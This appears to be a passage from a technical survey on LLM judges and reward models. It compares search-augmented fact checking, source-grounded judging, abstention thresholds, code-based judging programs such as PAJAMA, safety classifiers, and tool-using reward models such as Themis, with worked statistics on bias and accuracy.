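RewardAgent improved without a search engine, so most of the gain must have come from the procedure. An ablation by Peng and colleagues confirms this. They replaced the factuality check with a single score from GPT-4o mini, which has the same knowledge. The average of the normal and hard scores on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%, and the JudgeBench score fell from 68.2% to 52.9%. GPT-4o mini's knowledge evidently included many of the relevant facts, but the model did not use them when it scored a whole answer at once.

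The procedure probably helps because it separates the disputed claim from the prose around it. When the model writes its query, it is given only the question and the contradiction, so the answers' headings and length can't influence what it looks up. The model gets the full answers only at the last step, when it scores them.

In a different experiment, search itself produced a large gain. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) tested judges that marked short answers as right or wrong. Its system writes a query, summarises the top three search results, notes what is still missing and writes a better query, for three rounds. The table below gives the judge's chance-corrected agreement (κ) with the majority of three human annotators when GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that need several facts.

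| Method | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No search, majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| One search | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The second row makes the comparison fairer, because ten verdicts and the full three-round system both take ten model calls. Extra computation alone therefore explains only part of the gain. On AmbigQA, one plain search accounts for about half of the rise from 0.38 to 0.91, and summary and reflection add another 0.09. Going to three rounds adds the last 0.17, but this step adds both evidence and reasoning, so their effects can't be separated.

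Peng and colleagues did not test search without the structured procedure, and Badshah and colleagues did not test their procedure with the model relying on its memory instead of search. The second test would be easy to run and would show how much of the rise to 0.91 depends on web search.

The tasks also differ. JudgeBench takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, many of which need reasoning that a search snippet is unlikely to contain. One SAGE question is who sang the theme song of the television series *Half & Half*. A web page can state the answer in one line, and GPT-4o mini may not know it.

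### Giving the judge the right document

A search can return the wrong page. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, removed this risk by giving judges the document that an answer was supposed to follow. In one example, an assistant had three passages about building costs and replied that they did not give the average cost of adding a second floor, although one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs, but flagged the error when it also had the passages.

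Giving three judges the document raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795 on 1,100 claims from 11 datasets. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty claims that the judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Although the most expensive costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, the worst judge with the document did far better than the best one without it.

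This improvement is close to the most that outside evidence can achieve, because the labels record whether the document supports the claim, and a judge without the document has to guess what it contains. Outside evidence should help less when the judge assesses general knowledge, because it can use its memory, or when it searches the web, because it may not find the right page.

On news summaries, access to the article mainly made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to flag correct sentences as errors. Without the article, it flagged 93% of the sentences with errors and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, those figures fell to 84% and 31%.

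Badshah and colleagues found that judges without evidence had the opposite tendency. GPT-3.5 judging alone accepted 86% of its own answers on HotpotQA, while a reference-based grader accepted 50%. With the full search procedure, GPT-3.5 also accepted 50%. The prompts probably explain why one study's judge flagged almost everything and the other's accepted almost everything. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a list of error types to look for, while Badshah and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct. In both studies, the judge's verdicts were less one-sided when it had evidence.

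The figures from Badshah and colleagues suggest that this generosity is general leniency, though they describe it as self-enhancement. On AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 without search accepted 81% of its own answers, 88% of GPT-4o mini's and 86% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The reference-based grader accepted 67%, 63% and 67% respectively, so GPT-3.5 overrated its own answers the least. General leniency distorts scores for single answers, but it tends to cancel out in a preference pair because it raises both scores.

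### When the judge lacks the fact

The benefit of retrieval is clearest in small models. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on answers to questions from four datasets. The system searched for each question as written and added the top three results to the prompt. The judges' accuracy rose by 3 to 44 points in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset.

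The largest gain was on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and places. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in judging its own answers there rose from 44% to 88%. The smallest gain was on TriviaQA, where the same judge's accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's answers rose from 78% to 81%. Another small model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But labelling errors are unlikely to have produced a gain in every combination.

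These results agree with those from LongFact and RewardAgent. Retrieval helped most when the judge lacked the answer and a short passage could supply it. It added little when a strong judge could recall the fact with a good prompt. Current large models store far more facts than an 8-billion-parameter model, so they should gain less from retrieval on well-known subjects. Their training data still cannot cover last week's events or the contents of a private document.

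However, retrieval doesn't help every small judge. *RAL2M* (2026) added retrieved passages to the input of five judge models in a customer-service setting. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.6 points for four, but fell from 63.9% to 61.1% for Qwen, which had been the best of the five. The paper suggests that longer inputs and loosely related material can distract a judge.

### How bad evidence misleads a judge

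Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of wrong evidence by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a document of the right type and length that belonged to a different question. The answers came from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the errors.

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The answer and a wrong document | 76.1% | 20.9 |
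| The answer and its true source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

When given an irrelevant document, the judge flagged more of the text, and some of the extra flags matched real errors by chance. A test that counted only the errors found would therefore have shown a 15-point gain from the irrelevant document. Another language model decided which flags matched a marked error, so the error counts depend partly on that model's judgment.

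Evidence can also mislead a judge when it is accurate but incomplete. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct, human-written summary beside the article in the news experiment, the share of correct sentences that the judge wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. Two good summaries of one article can select different facts, and the judge seems to have treated any sentence missing from the reference as unsupported, even when the article supported it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

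A web search can lead a judge to reject a true claim when the pages it finds don't mention that claim. For example, a page about the Tower of Pisa that doesn't mention its marble gives no reason to doubt that the tower is made of marble, but a judge that must choose between true and false may mark the claim as false. Letting the fact checker report "not found" would at least separate missing evidence from contradicting evidence.

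The results also depend on the search engine. Badshah and colleagues tested their system with three. With one search per answer on HotpotQA, agreement with the human annotators was 0.60 with Brave and 0.58 with Serper, but 0.36 with Tavily, slightly worse than with no search. After three rounds of refined queries, Tavily reached 0.67 and the other two about 0.70. On AmbigQA, a large gap remained after three rounds, with Serper at 0.91 and Tavily at 0.70. A developer who tests only one search engine could therefore wrongly conclude that search in general does or doesn't work.

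Giving a judge more text does not necessarily improve its judgments. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, kept 98% of its ability to find errors, though false complaints rose slightly. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In the SAGE experiments, a fourth round of searching made the judge worse, which Badshah and colleagues attribute to redundant and irrelevant material.

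A judge can still reach a wrong verdict when the evidence is accurate. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which their system disagreed with the human majority. In 32 of them, the search had returned accurate evidence, but the judge misread it or reasoned badly from it. The system also cannot rate sources, so several websites that repeat the same mistake look like confirmation. This adds to the risk, shown earlier with incomplete records of internet standards, that a judge relies too heavily on a report.

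### Searching only when unsure

A full SAGE check takes about 26 seconds per answer, compared with less than 2 for a plain judge, though it costs under half a cent with GPT-4o mini. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* saves searches by first asking the judge for a verdict from memory. The system measures the judge's uncertainty from the probability p that it gives to the word "True":

U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

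U is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If U is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches, queries the judge again, and accepts the new verdict if U is below a second threshold. If U is still too high, the system gives no verdict.

The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 20%, and the system uses labelled examples to set thresholds that meet it. Because the error rate observed on those examples could be low by chance, the system compares the target with an upper confidence limit on the error rate. For example, if 60 of 400 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 15% but the 95% upper limit is about 18%, so the thresholds would meet a 20% target but not a 15% one. The proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the system searches many pairs of thresholds for the best one. In the experiments,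 the average error rate still stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations.

The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers on which each judge returned a verdict under a 20% error limit, first without retrieval and then with it.

| Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47 → 91 | 1 → 14 | 4 → 100 | 0 → 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 → 100 | 7 → 82 | 3 → 100 | 5 → 74 |
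| Qwen3-14B | 87 → 100 | 14 → 81 | 15 → 100 | 35 → 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 → 100 | 22 → 83 | 21 → 100 | 40 → 85 |

Retrieval raised the judge's uncertainty in 14% to 29% of cases, and the second threshold filters out many of the resulting verdicts. Search results change over time, so Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two datasets about three months later. Many of the top results were different, but the original thresholds still kept the error rate below the target.

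A 20% error rate is high for training data, but a stricter limit leaves few verdicts. With a 5% limit, no judge returned a verdict on more than 21% of the answers in any dataset, or on more than 1% of the answers in NQ-Open. Larger judges would probably do better, but the paper did not test any.

A judge can stay within a limit on its error rate and still be biased. Suppose a developer builds preference pairs by matching an answer that the judge accepted with one that it rejected. Suppose also that 20% of acceptances and 20% of rejections are wrong, independently, and that this is within the limit. Then 64% of the labels are right and 4% are reversed. In the other 32% of pairs, the two answers are either both correct or both incorrect, so factual accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. If the judge's errors tend to favor longer answers, those pairs will train a model to write longer answers.

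## Judging programs and specialised evaluators

The checks described so far run again for every pair, usually with several model calls each time. A judging program is code that a language model writes once and that can then score any number of answers on an ordinary processor. The best-studied system of this kind is PAJAMA, which Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) introduced in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* and Huang and colleagues rebuilt in *Codifying the Judge* (2026). PAJAMA's programs try to score general quality, such as coherence or relevance, from features that code can count, whereas RewardAgent's programs test exact instructions such as a word limit.

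### How PAJAMA reaches a verdict

The 2026 version has five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 receives one of ten criteria, such as relevance, clarity or factual accuracy, along with ten labelled pairs from the dataset. It writes a Python function that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score. The researchers collected 80 functions per dataset and used a text comparison to weed out near-copies.
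2. The system rescales each program's scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts the second answer's score from the first's. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program votes for the higher-scoring answer. Otherwise it abstains.
3. Up to 500 labelled validation pairs set the thresholds. The system drops programs that do worse than chance and keeps the most accurate of the rest, which left between 8 and 21 programs per dataset.
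4. A label model estimates how reliable each program is from the patterns of agreement among them. It turns their votes into a probability that the first answer is better.
5. When this probability is close to 0.5, or every program abstains, an LLM judge decides the pair.

Suppose a program's scores range from 20 to 90, and it scores two answers 62 and 55. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, a difference of 0.1. The program votes for the first answer if the threshold is 0.05 and abstains if it is 0.12.

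### How much weight each vote deserves

The best way to combine votes has a simple form if the programs err independently. Suppose that either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and that program i picks the better answer with probability pᵢ. A vote for answer 1 is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely when answer 1 is better as when answer 2 is. Independence lets us multiply these ratios. Writing xᵢ = +1 for a vote for answer 1, −1 for a vote for answer 2 and 0 for an abstention, and taking logarithms, we get

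ln(odds that answer 1 is better) = Σ xᵢ · ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

So each program's vote has the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), and answer 1 should win when the weighted sum is positive. This rule picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes, so no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit it to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). They add that when the accuracies are only estimates, no single rule is best in every case.

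For example, three programs with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If the best program votes for answer 1 and the other two vote for answer 2, the weighted sum favours answer 1 by about 0.58. The odds that answer 1 is correct are 4/(1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 1.78, which is a probability of 0.64. It would take four programs with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the best program.

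A simple majority vote of these three programs is right 74.4% of the time, while the best program alone is right 80% of the time. The weighted vote always matches the best program's, so it also scores 80%. The weaker programs' votes are still useful for estimating confidence in the verdict, which is right with probability 0.90 when both agree with the best program, 0.80 when one does and 0.64 when neither does. A system that sends its least certain pairs to an LLM judge would start with those where neither agrees.

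The label model has to find the accuracies without knowing the right answers. A simplified version shows how this is possible. For independent programs, let mᵢⱼ be the share of pairs on which programs i and j agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then mᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1), and three programs give three equations for three unknowns:

(2p₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ · m₁₃ / m₂₃

In the example, the best program agrees with each of the others on 56% of pairs, and those two agree with each other on 52%. This gives m₁₂ = m₁₃ = 0.12 and m₂₃ = 0.04, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.36 and p₁ = 0.8, which is the correct value. The calculation also requires assuming that the programs do better than chance.

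### When programs share their mistakes

Now suppose the two weaker programs are copies of each other. Together they carry one vote's worth of information, so when the best program disagrees with them, its probability of being right should be 0.73, not 0.64. The estimated accuracies are off by much more. The copies always agree, so m₂₃ = 1, and the formula gives the best program an accuracy of 0.56 and each copy an accuracy of 1. Because the label model treats agreement as evidence of reliability, it will follow the copies every time.

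PAJAMA's text comparison guards against literal copies but cannot catch two differently written programs that both reward citations. One of Huang and colleagues' tests suggests that such overlap is common. They drew programs at random instead of keeping only the better ones. Averaged over the five datasets, single programs were right on 62.1% of pairs, committees of 20 on 71.1% and committees of 50 on 71.4%. If 50 programs with an accuracy of 62.1% erred independently, a simple majority would be right about 96% of the time. Wrong or debatable labels explain part of this gap of roughly 25 points, since even the best LLM judges reached only about 88% on these datasets, but shared errors must also contribute.

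LLM judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39 this is about 2.2. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached 94%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the score to only 72.2%, and Dawid-Skene, a method that estimates reliability from agreement much as PAJAMA's label model does, lowered it to 70.7%.

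The label model helped more in the 2025 version of PAJAMA, where it beat a simple majority vote of 52 programs by 5.2 points on Prometheus, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had graded. Machine-written programs probably vary more in quality than Kohli's nine models, whose error rates were all between 28% and 36%, so there is more to gain from weighting the programs' votes.

Weighting judges' votes cannot remove a preference that most of the judges share. To address this, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that several hidden factors drive the scores, including the true quality of the answer and features such as length that affect many judges at once. It separates these factors using the correlations between judges, and it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. By default, it takes the strongest shared factor to be quality, so if length affects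 every judge's scores more than quality does, it will mistake length for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the factors.

### Accuracy, speed and the fallback judge

PAJAMA's programs agreed with the labels on 78.1% of pairs on average and judged 439 pairs per second on a desktop processor. OLMo 2 13B scored 79.7% at 9.3 pairs per second on one GPU. The claim that the programs match a mid-sized model at 47 times the speed is based on this comparison. The similarly sized Qwen2.5-14B scored 87.8% at nearly the same speed as OLMo, so the programs match a weak model of that size.

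The comparison also favours the programs somewhat. Their author saw labelled examples from each dataset, and their thresholds and selection were based on validation labels from the same dataset, while the LLM judges got one general prompt. This difference may partly explain why the programs scored 72.2% on MultiPref, which has human labels, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 68.4%. The advantage doesn't depend on writing new code for each dataset, because programs written for a different dataset lost only 1.6 points on average once the thresholds and selection were refitted.

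Whether the fallback raises accuracy depends on the judge behind it. The table gives percent agreement averaged over the five datasets.

| Fallback judge | Judge alone | Programs, with 13% of pairs sent to the judge | Programs, with 42% of pairs sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.0 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.4 | 80.8 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.8 |

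With a weak judge, the combination outperforms either part alone. With a strong judge, its benefit is speed. Sending 42% of the pairs to the judge makes the system about 2.3 times as fast as the judge alone, but about 3 points less accurate.

The fallback to the LLM judge also misses biases that most of the programs share. It is used only when the programs disagree or their combined vote is nearly even. If most of them reward bullet points, they will agree on a pair in which only one answer has bullet points, and the pair will not be sent to the judge. For pairs that are sent, the judge's own biases, including position bias, can affect the verdict.

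### Two papers, two sets of bias results

Both papers use pairs of answers matched for quality, with one answer in each pair altered. Each cell in the table gives the flip rate, then the altered answer's win rate, both in percent. The 2025 flip rates are 100 minus the paper's reported consistency. "Edited" refers to a revision of the 2026 programs.

| Alteration | Programs, 2025 | Qwen2.5-14B, 2025 | Programs, 2026 | Programs, 2026, edited | Qwen2.5-14B, 2026 |
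|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order reversed | 14.1 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| Rich formatting | 41.6 / 27.5 | 46.7 / 45.8 | 23.1 / 48.9 | 13.7 / 53.3 | 16.1 / 42.4 |
| Unsupported references | 42.3 / 2.8 | 55.9 / 81.2 | 20.3 / 47.1 | 17.3 / 43.2 | 18.2 / 42.8 |
| Gendered wording | 44.4 / 15.5 | 56.6 / 4.9 | 7.7 / 46.3 | 3.7 / 36.2 | 1.0 / 5.5 |
| Padding | – | – | 9.3 / 16.8 | 3.3 / 9.7 | 2.9 / 7.9 |

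The zero for order follows from the design, because each program scores one answer at a time and isn't given the order. The 2025 programs also scored answers one at a time, but their flip rate was 14.1%, most likely because a tie counted as a vote for the second answer. In the 2026 version, a program can abstain instead.

The programs have a lower average flip rate than Qwen2.5-14B (12.1% against 15.6%) only because of this zero. Without the order test, the programs average 15.1% and Qwen 9.5%, so changes to the content flip the programs' verdicts more often. As the first section reported, current general-purpose judges have little position bias left, so the programs' one clear advantage would matter little against one of them.

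The programs' average win rate in 2026, meaning how often they chose the altered answer, was 39.8%, compared with 24.6% for Qwen. Both papers treat a lower figure as better, which makes the programs look worse. But if the two answers are equally good and the alteration is irrelevant, a fair judge should choose the altered one about half the time, and the programs come close to that for formatting, references and gendered wording. About two-thirds of the difference between the averages comes from gendered wording, while for formatting and references the programs' win rates are only 4 to 7 points above Qwen's. In the gendered wording test, one answer takes a male-only perspective, and Qwen almost never chose it. Many readers would call that perspective a flaw, in which case Qwen was right to reject the answer, and the programs probably didn't detect the flaw because they mostly count words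 and phrases.

### Why the reference result moved from 2.8% to 47.1%

This change is too large to be due to chance. The percentages in both papers are consistent with a set of 142 pairs. A few pairs are missing from the 2026 programs' results, probably because the committee abstained on them. The answer with the unsupported reference therefore won about four pairs in 2025 and about 65 in 2026.

The programs differed between the 2025 and 2026 versions. In 2025, GPT-4o wrote 52 programs from six criteria, none of which mentions citations. In 2026, the test was run on a committee of eight programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. Of the ten criteria for that version, the one on factual accuracy calls for checking for language associated with verifiable facts, such as citations, names, dates and numbers. Another rewards real-world references, and a third rewards lists and headers. A program without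 web access can detect a citation but cannot check whether the source exists. The criteria therefore encourage the bias that the test measures, although Huang and colleagues don't say which criteria the eight programs came from.

The test also seems to have changed between the two papers. Both took their reference pairs from the same earlier study and tested Qwen2.5-14B, yet that model's win rate fell from 81.2% to 42.8%. Its win rates for formatting and gendered wording barely changed, but its flip rates fell from 46.7% to 16.1% for formatting and from 56.6% to 1.0% for gendered wording. The two papers must have run or scored the tests differently, perhaps with a different judging prompt or a different way of counting flips and wins, so the programs' two figures are not comparable.

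The 2.8% is odd even by itself. Huang and colleagues explain it by noting that the 2025 programs gave no extra weight to citations. But a judge that ignores citations should not change its verdict when one is added, and these programs changed 42.3% of theirs. The answer with the reference won no more than 2.8% of pairs, so at most that share of verdicts can have moved towards it. If both figures describe the same trials, at least 39% of the verdicts moved away from an answer because it had gained a reference, which is a bias against references. A readability formula that penalises strings of names and years could produce this bias, and so could the rule for ties if the altered answer usually came first.

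The 2025 paper reports an average win rate of 20.3% for the programs, but the three figures in its table average 15.3%.

### Editing the programs

Because the scoring rules are ordinary code, a developer can look for the lines that cause a bias and delete them. Huang and colleagues gave the 2026 programs to Claude Code, a coding agent, and described four biases to remove. Among other changes, it removed bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headers that end in a colon.

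All four content flip rates fell, with the largest drop for formatting, from 23.1% to 13.7%. Their average fell from 15.1% to 9.5%, level with Qwen2.5-14B. The win rate fell for references, gendered wording and padding but rose for formatting, from 48.9% to 53.3%. That rise is a worse result by the paper's standard, but it amounts to about five pairs, and both values are within sampling error of 50%.

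The instructions to the coding agent described the same four alterations that the test used, so the result is little evidence about biases that nobody has named. Huang and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for the edited programs. If good answers in a dataset tend to have more structure, removing the bonus for lists will somewhat reduce agreement with the labels.

### Writing a program for each question

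*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to search engines, where a judge grades how relevant each document is to a query. Its system, ExecJudges, has Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each query. Each program answers fixed questions about a document, such as whether it is on topic and whether it contains an exact answer. A formula outside the generated code turns each program's answers into a grade, and the system averages the three grades and rounds down.

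The table gives agreement with professional human assessors, measured by Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The first three collections contain short passages, and the last two longer documents. The labels in the last three rows are 16 human grades per query.

| Judge | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | DL 2021 | Robust04 | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecJudges | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
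| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| ExecJudges, with labels | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with labels | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Trained classifier, with labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The programs judge passages about as well as a current LLM judge, and better than it when given a few labels, but they do worse on documents. Agichtein and colleagues developed their prompts on the first two collections and made some changes after a pilot on the third, so the weaker results on the last two are the fairer test.

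The programs' typical mistakes come from matching words. For a query about what cold bridging is, one good passage explains that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that isn't insulation. All the programs gave it the lowest grade because they looked for phrases such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", which the passage doesn't contain.

These programs had to be specific to the query, since a single program for all queries scored between −0.09 and 0.12 on the three passage collections. This requirement limits their use for preference data. Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and they become cheaper than Claude Sonnet 5.5 only beyond about 200 to 350 documents. A preference dataset usually has a handful of answers per prompt, so the LLM judge would be cheaper. PAJAMA avoids this cost by reusing its programs for every prompt, so they can check only for general signs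 of quality.

Repairing the programs also worked less well than in PAJAMA. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of using labelled errors to correct programs, and none improved agreement on new passages. It is evidently easier to delete an identifiable rule, such as a bonus for bullet points, than to infer a better rule from a few mistakes.

### Classifiers for harm and for support

Some properties are hard to detect with hand-written rules. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) ran a program that searched answers for set phrases. It marked fewer than 1% of answers as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The paper's LLM judge agreed closely with people (κ = 0.86). A specialised classifier is a middle option between a rule-based program and an LLM judge. Developers train a model, usually a small one, on many labelled examples of a single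 property, and it returns a label or a score for each new text.

Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are two such classifiers for safety. A judge can use their output in any of the ways described earlier, as a term in a sum, a veto or a line in a report. The developer needs to know what the classifier counts as harm, because there is no single standard and a label of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show which criterion decided it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared LLM judges on six safety criteria and found that they often reached contrasting verdicts on the same input and disagreed more on some criteria than on others.

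An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and classifies the claim as supported by the passage, contradicted by it, or neither. A fact checker could use one instead of a language model to read the search results, and the "neither" label would provide the "not found" option that the Evaluation Agent lacks.

Kohli's nine judges did this task, although they were general models rather than specialised ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. About half of the errors on those items were false reports of a contradiction, while contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels. A fact checker with this tendency would reject more of the true claims that its sources don't mention.

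Few studies measure what a trained classifier adds to a judge. You et al. discuss the tools used in 34 judges, including search, code, solvers and vision models, but not text classifiers for harm or support. The 2025 version of PAJAMA included small trained models for hate speech and factual accuracy, but the paper reports no test of the system without them that would show what they contributed. A reward model trained on the system's labels did 2.7% worse on safety than the model it started from.

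*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. Three models turned written criteria into scoring programs, with and without a set of ready-made text tools. The tools include checks for harmful instructions, refusals and medical warning signs, and simpler checks for readability and keywords. The figures are percent agreement, without → with the tools.

| Program writer | HealthBench (medical) | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (general) |
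|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 → 48 | 81 → 82 | 64 → 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 → 52 | 82 → 87 | 75 → 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 → 42 | 76 → 91 | 65 → 70 |

The largest gain is on arguments, where checks for medical warning signs and harmful instructions hardly matter. On medical answers, where those checks should be most useful, no version did much better than 50%. A score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a program preferred the worse answers, because ties count as errors. The prompts for the tool versions on the medical and argument sets also contained three example programs, so the tools may not be the only cause of the gains there. Dhole and colleagues report that efficiency-focused models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes wrote code that called the tools without making real use of them.

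### How a classifier brings its own bias

A classifier learns from its training examples both what a property looks like and how common it is. On Robust04, the trained classifier in the table of search results was given 16 labelled documents per query, of which nine were relevant on average, but only 3.5% of the test documents were relevant. It therefore marked far too many as relevant and scored 0.13, while programs written with the same 16 labels scored 0.42.

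If the share of relevant documents were the only difference between training and use, Bayes' rule would give the correction. The developer would subtract the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds from the classifier's log-odds:

ln[ (9/7) / (0.035/0.965) ] ≈ 3.6

Agichtein and colleagues tried an ideal version of this remedy, with cut-offs that gave each query exactly the right number of documents at each grade. The classifier's score rose from 0.13 to 0.39, close to the programs' 0.42, so the cut-offs explain most of the original gap.

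A harm classifier can fail in the same way. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and 2% of the answers in a preference dataset are harmful. About 84% of the answers it flags are then harmless. These mistakes would probably cluster on text that resembles the harmful training examples, such as advice about drug doses. The errors cancel when the classifier wrongly flags both answers in a pair, but when it flags only the more detailed one, vetoing that answer makes the vaguer one win. The dataset then gains a consistent preference for vague answers that the LLM judge may never have had.

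## Training a judge to use tools

In most of the systems described so far, a prompt or a fixed sequence of steps determines when a general-purpose model runs a tool. Developers can also train the judge by rewarding verdicts that match a reference label, so that it learns when a tool helps. This has raised accuracy considerably. Its effect on bias is unknown, because the papers on the four systems below report accuracy but no direct tests for bias.

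### Themis, an early design

Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model called Themis to call tools before it scores an answer. They started from Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model of the time. Themis handles each answer in five steps:

1. It writes a thought about whether it needs a tool.
2. It writes a call to the tool, such as a weather lookup for New York on 24 June 2023.
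3. It receives the tool's output, and may go back to step 1 for another call.
4. It writes a rationale that relates the output to the question and the answer.
5. A final layer of the network turns all of this into one number, the reward.

The training loss combines ordinary reward modelling with imitation:

L = L_RM + Σ (L_tool + β · L_observation) + ω · L_rationale, summed over the tool calls

L_RM is the usual pairwise loss, which is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other. The remaining terms train the model to reproduce the tool calls, tool outputs and rationales in the training examples. The switches β and ω are each 0 or 1.

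The dataset has about 15,000 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and covers seven tools. GPT-4 wrote the tool calls, the rationales and many of the worse answers. The table shows percent agreement for Themis and for the same base model trained as an ordinary reward model. The pair counts are inferred from the percentages.

| Tool | Test pairs | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
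| Calendar | 106 | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Calculator | 154 | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Weather | 158 | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Code interpreter | 189 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Translator | 300 | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia | 284 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google search | 134 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Several tools | 144 | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| All | 1,469 | 75.6 | 93.3 |

Translation accounts for about two-thirds of the overall gain. The model without tools chose the right translation in only a third of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. It must have favored some feature of the wrong translations, as with the failing programs in the APPS experiment, but the results don't show which feature. With Google search, Themis judged ten fewer pairs correctly. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model on the search examples alone, search helped by 11 points. They attribute the drop in Themis to the mixed sources of the search data, especially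 Reddit, though with 134 pairs some of it could be chance.

Li and colleagues also checked whether Themis uses the tool's output. They took pairs that it had judged correctly and changed the tool's output, for instance from "sunny" to "raining", so that the right answer became wrong. Themis's accuracy, measured against the changed output, fell only slightly. Themis therefore relies on its tools, and incorrect output would presumably influence its judgments as much as correct output does.

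### The attempt to reuse Themis

Findeis and colleagues later ran Themis on their pairs of long factual answers, hard mathematics problems, programs, and chat and safety answers. It agreed with the labels 48.0% to 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. One reason they suggest is that Themis's code tool needs unit tests for each problem, which ordinary preference pairs don't include, so the tool ran without returning anything useful. Another is that the underlying model is small. They also could not rule out a mistake in their own set-up or a more basic limitation of Themis.

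Missing unit tests cannot explain the result on long factual answers, because that result depends on search, the weakest tool in the original paper. Results in the original paper also suggest that Themis may transfer poorly to other datasets. On 150 pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, Themis scored 55.0%, compared with 93.3% on its own test set. Further training on 500 HH-RLHF examples raised its HH-RLHF score to 70.0%, but the ordinary reward model reached 65.8% with the same examples.

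### How TIR-Judge learns

Themis learns to use tools by imitating calls that GPT-4 wrote. TIR-Judge, the system in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, learns mostly by trial and error. It starts from Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and its only tool is Python.

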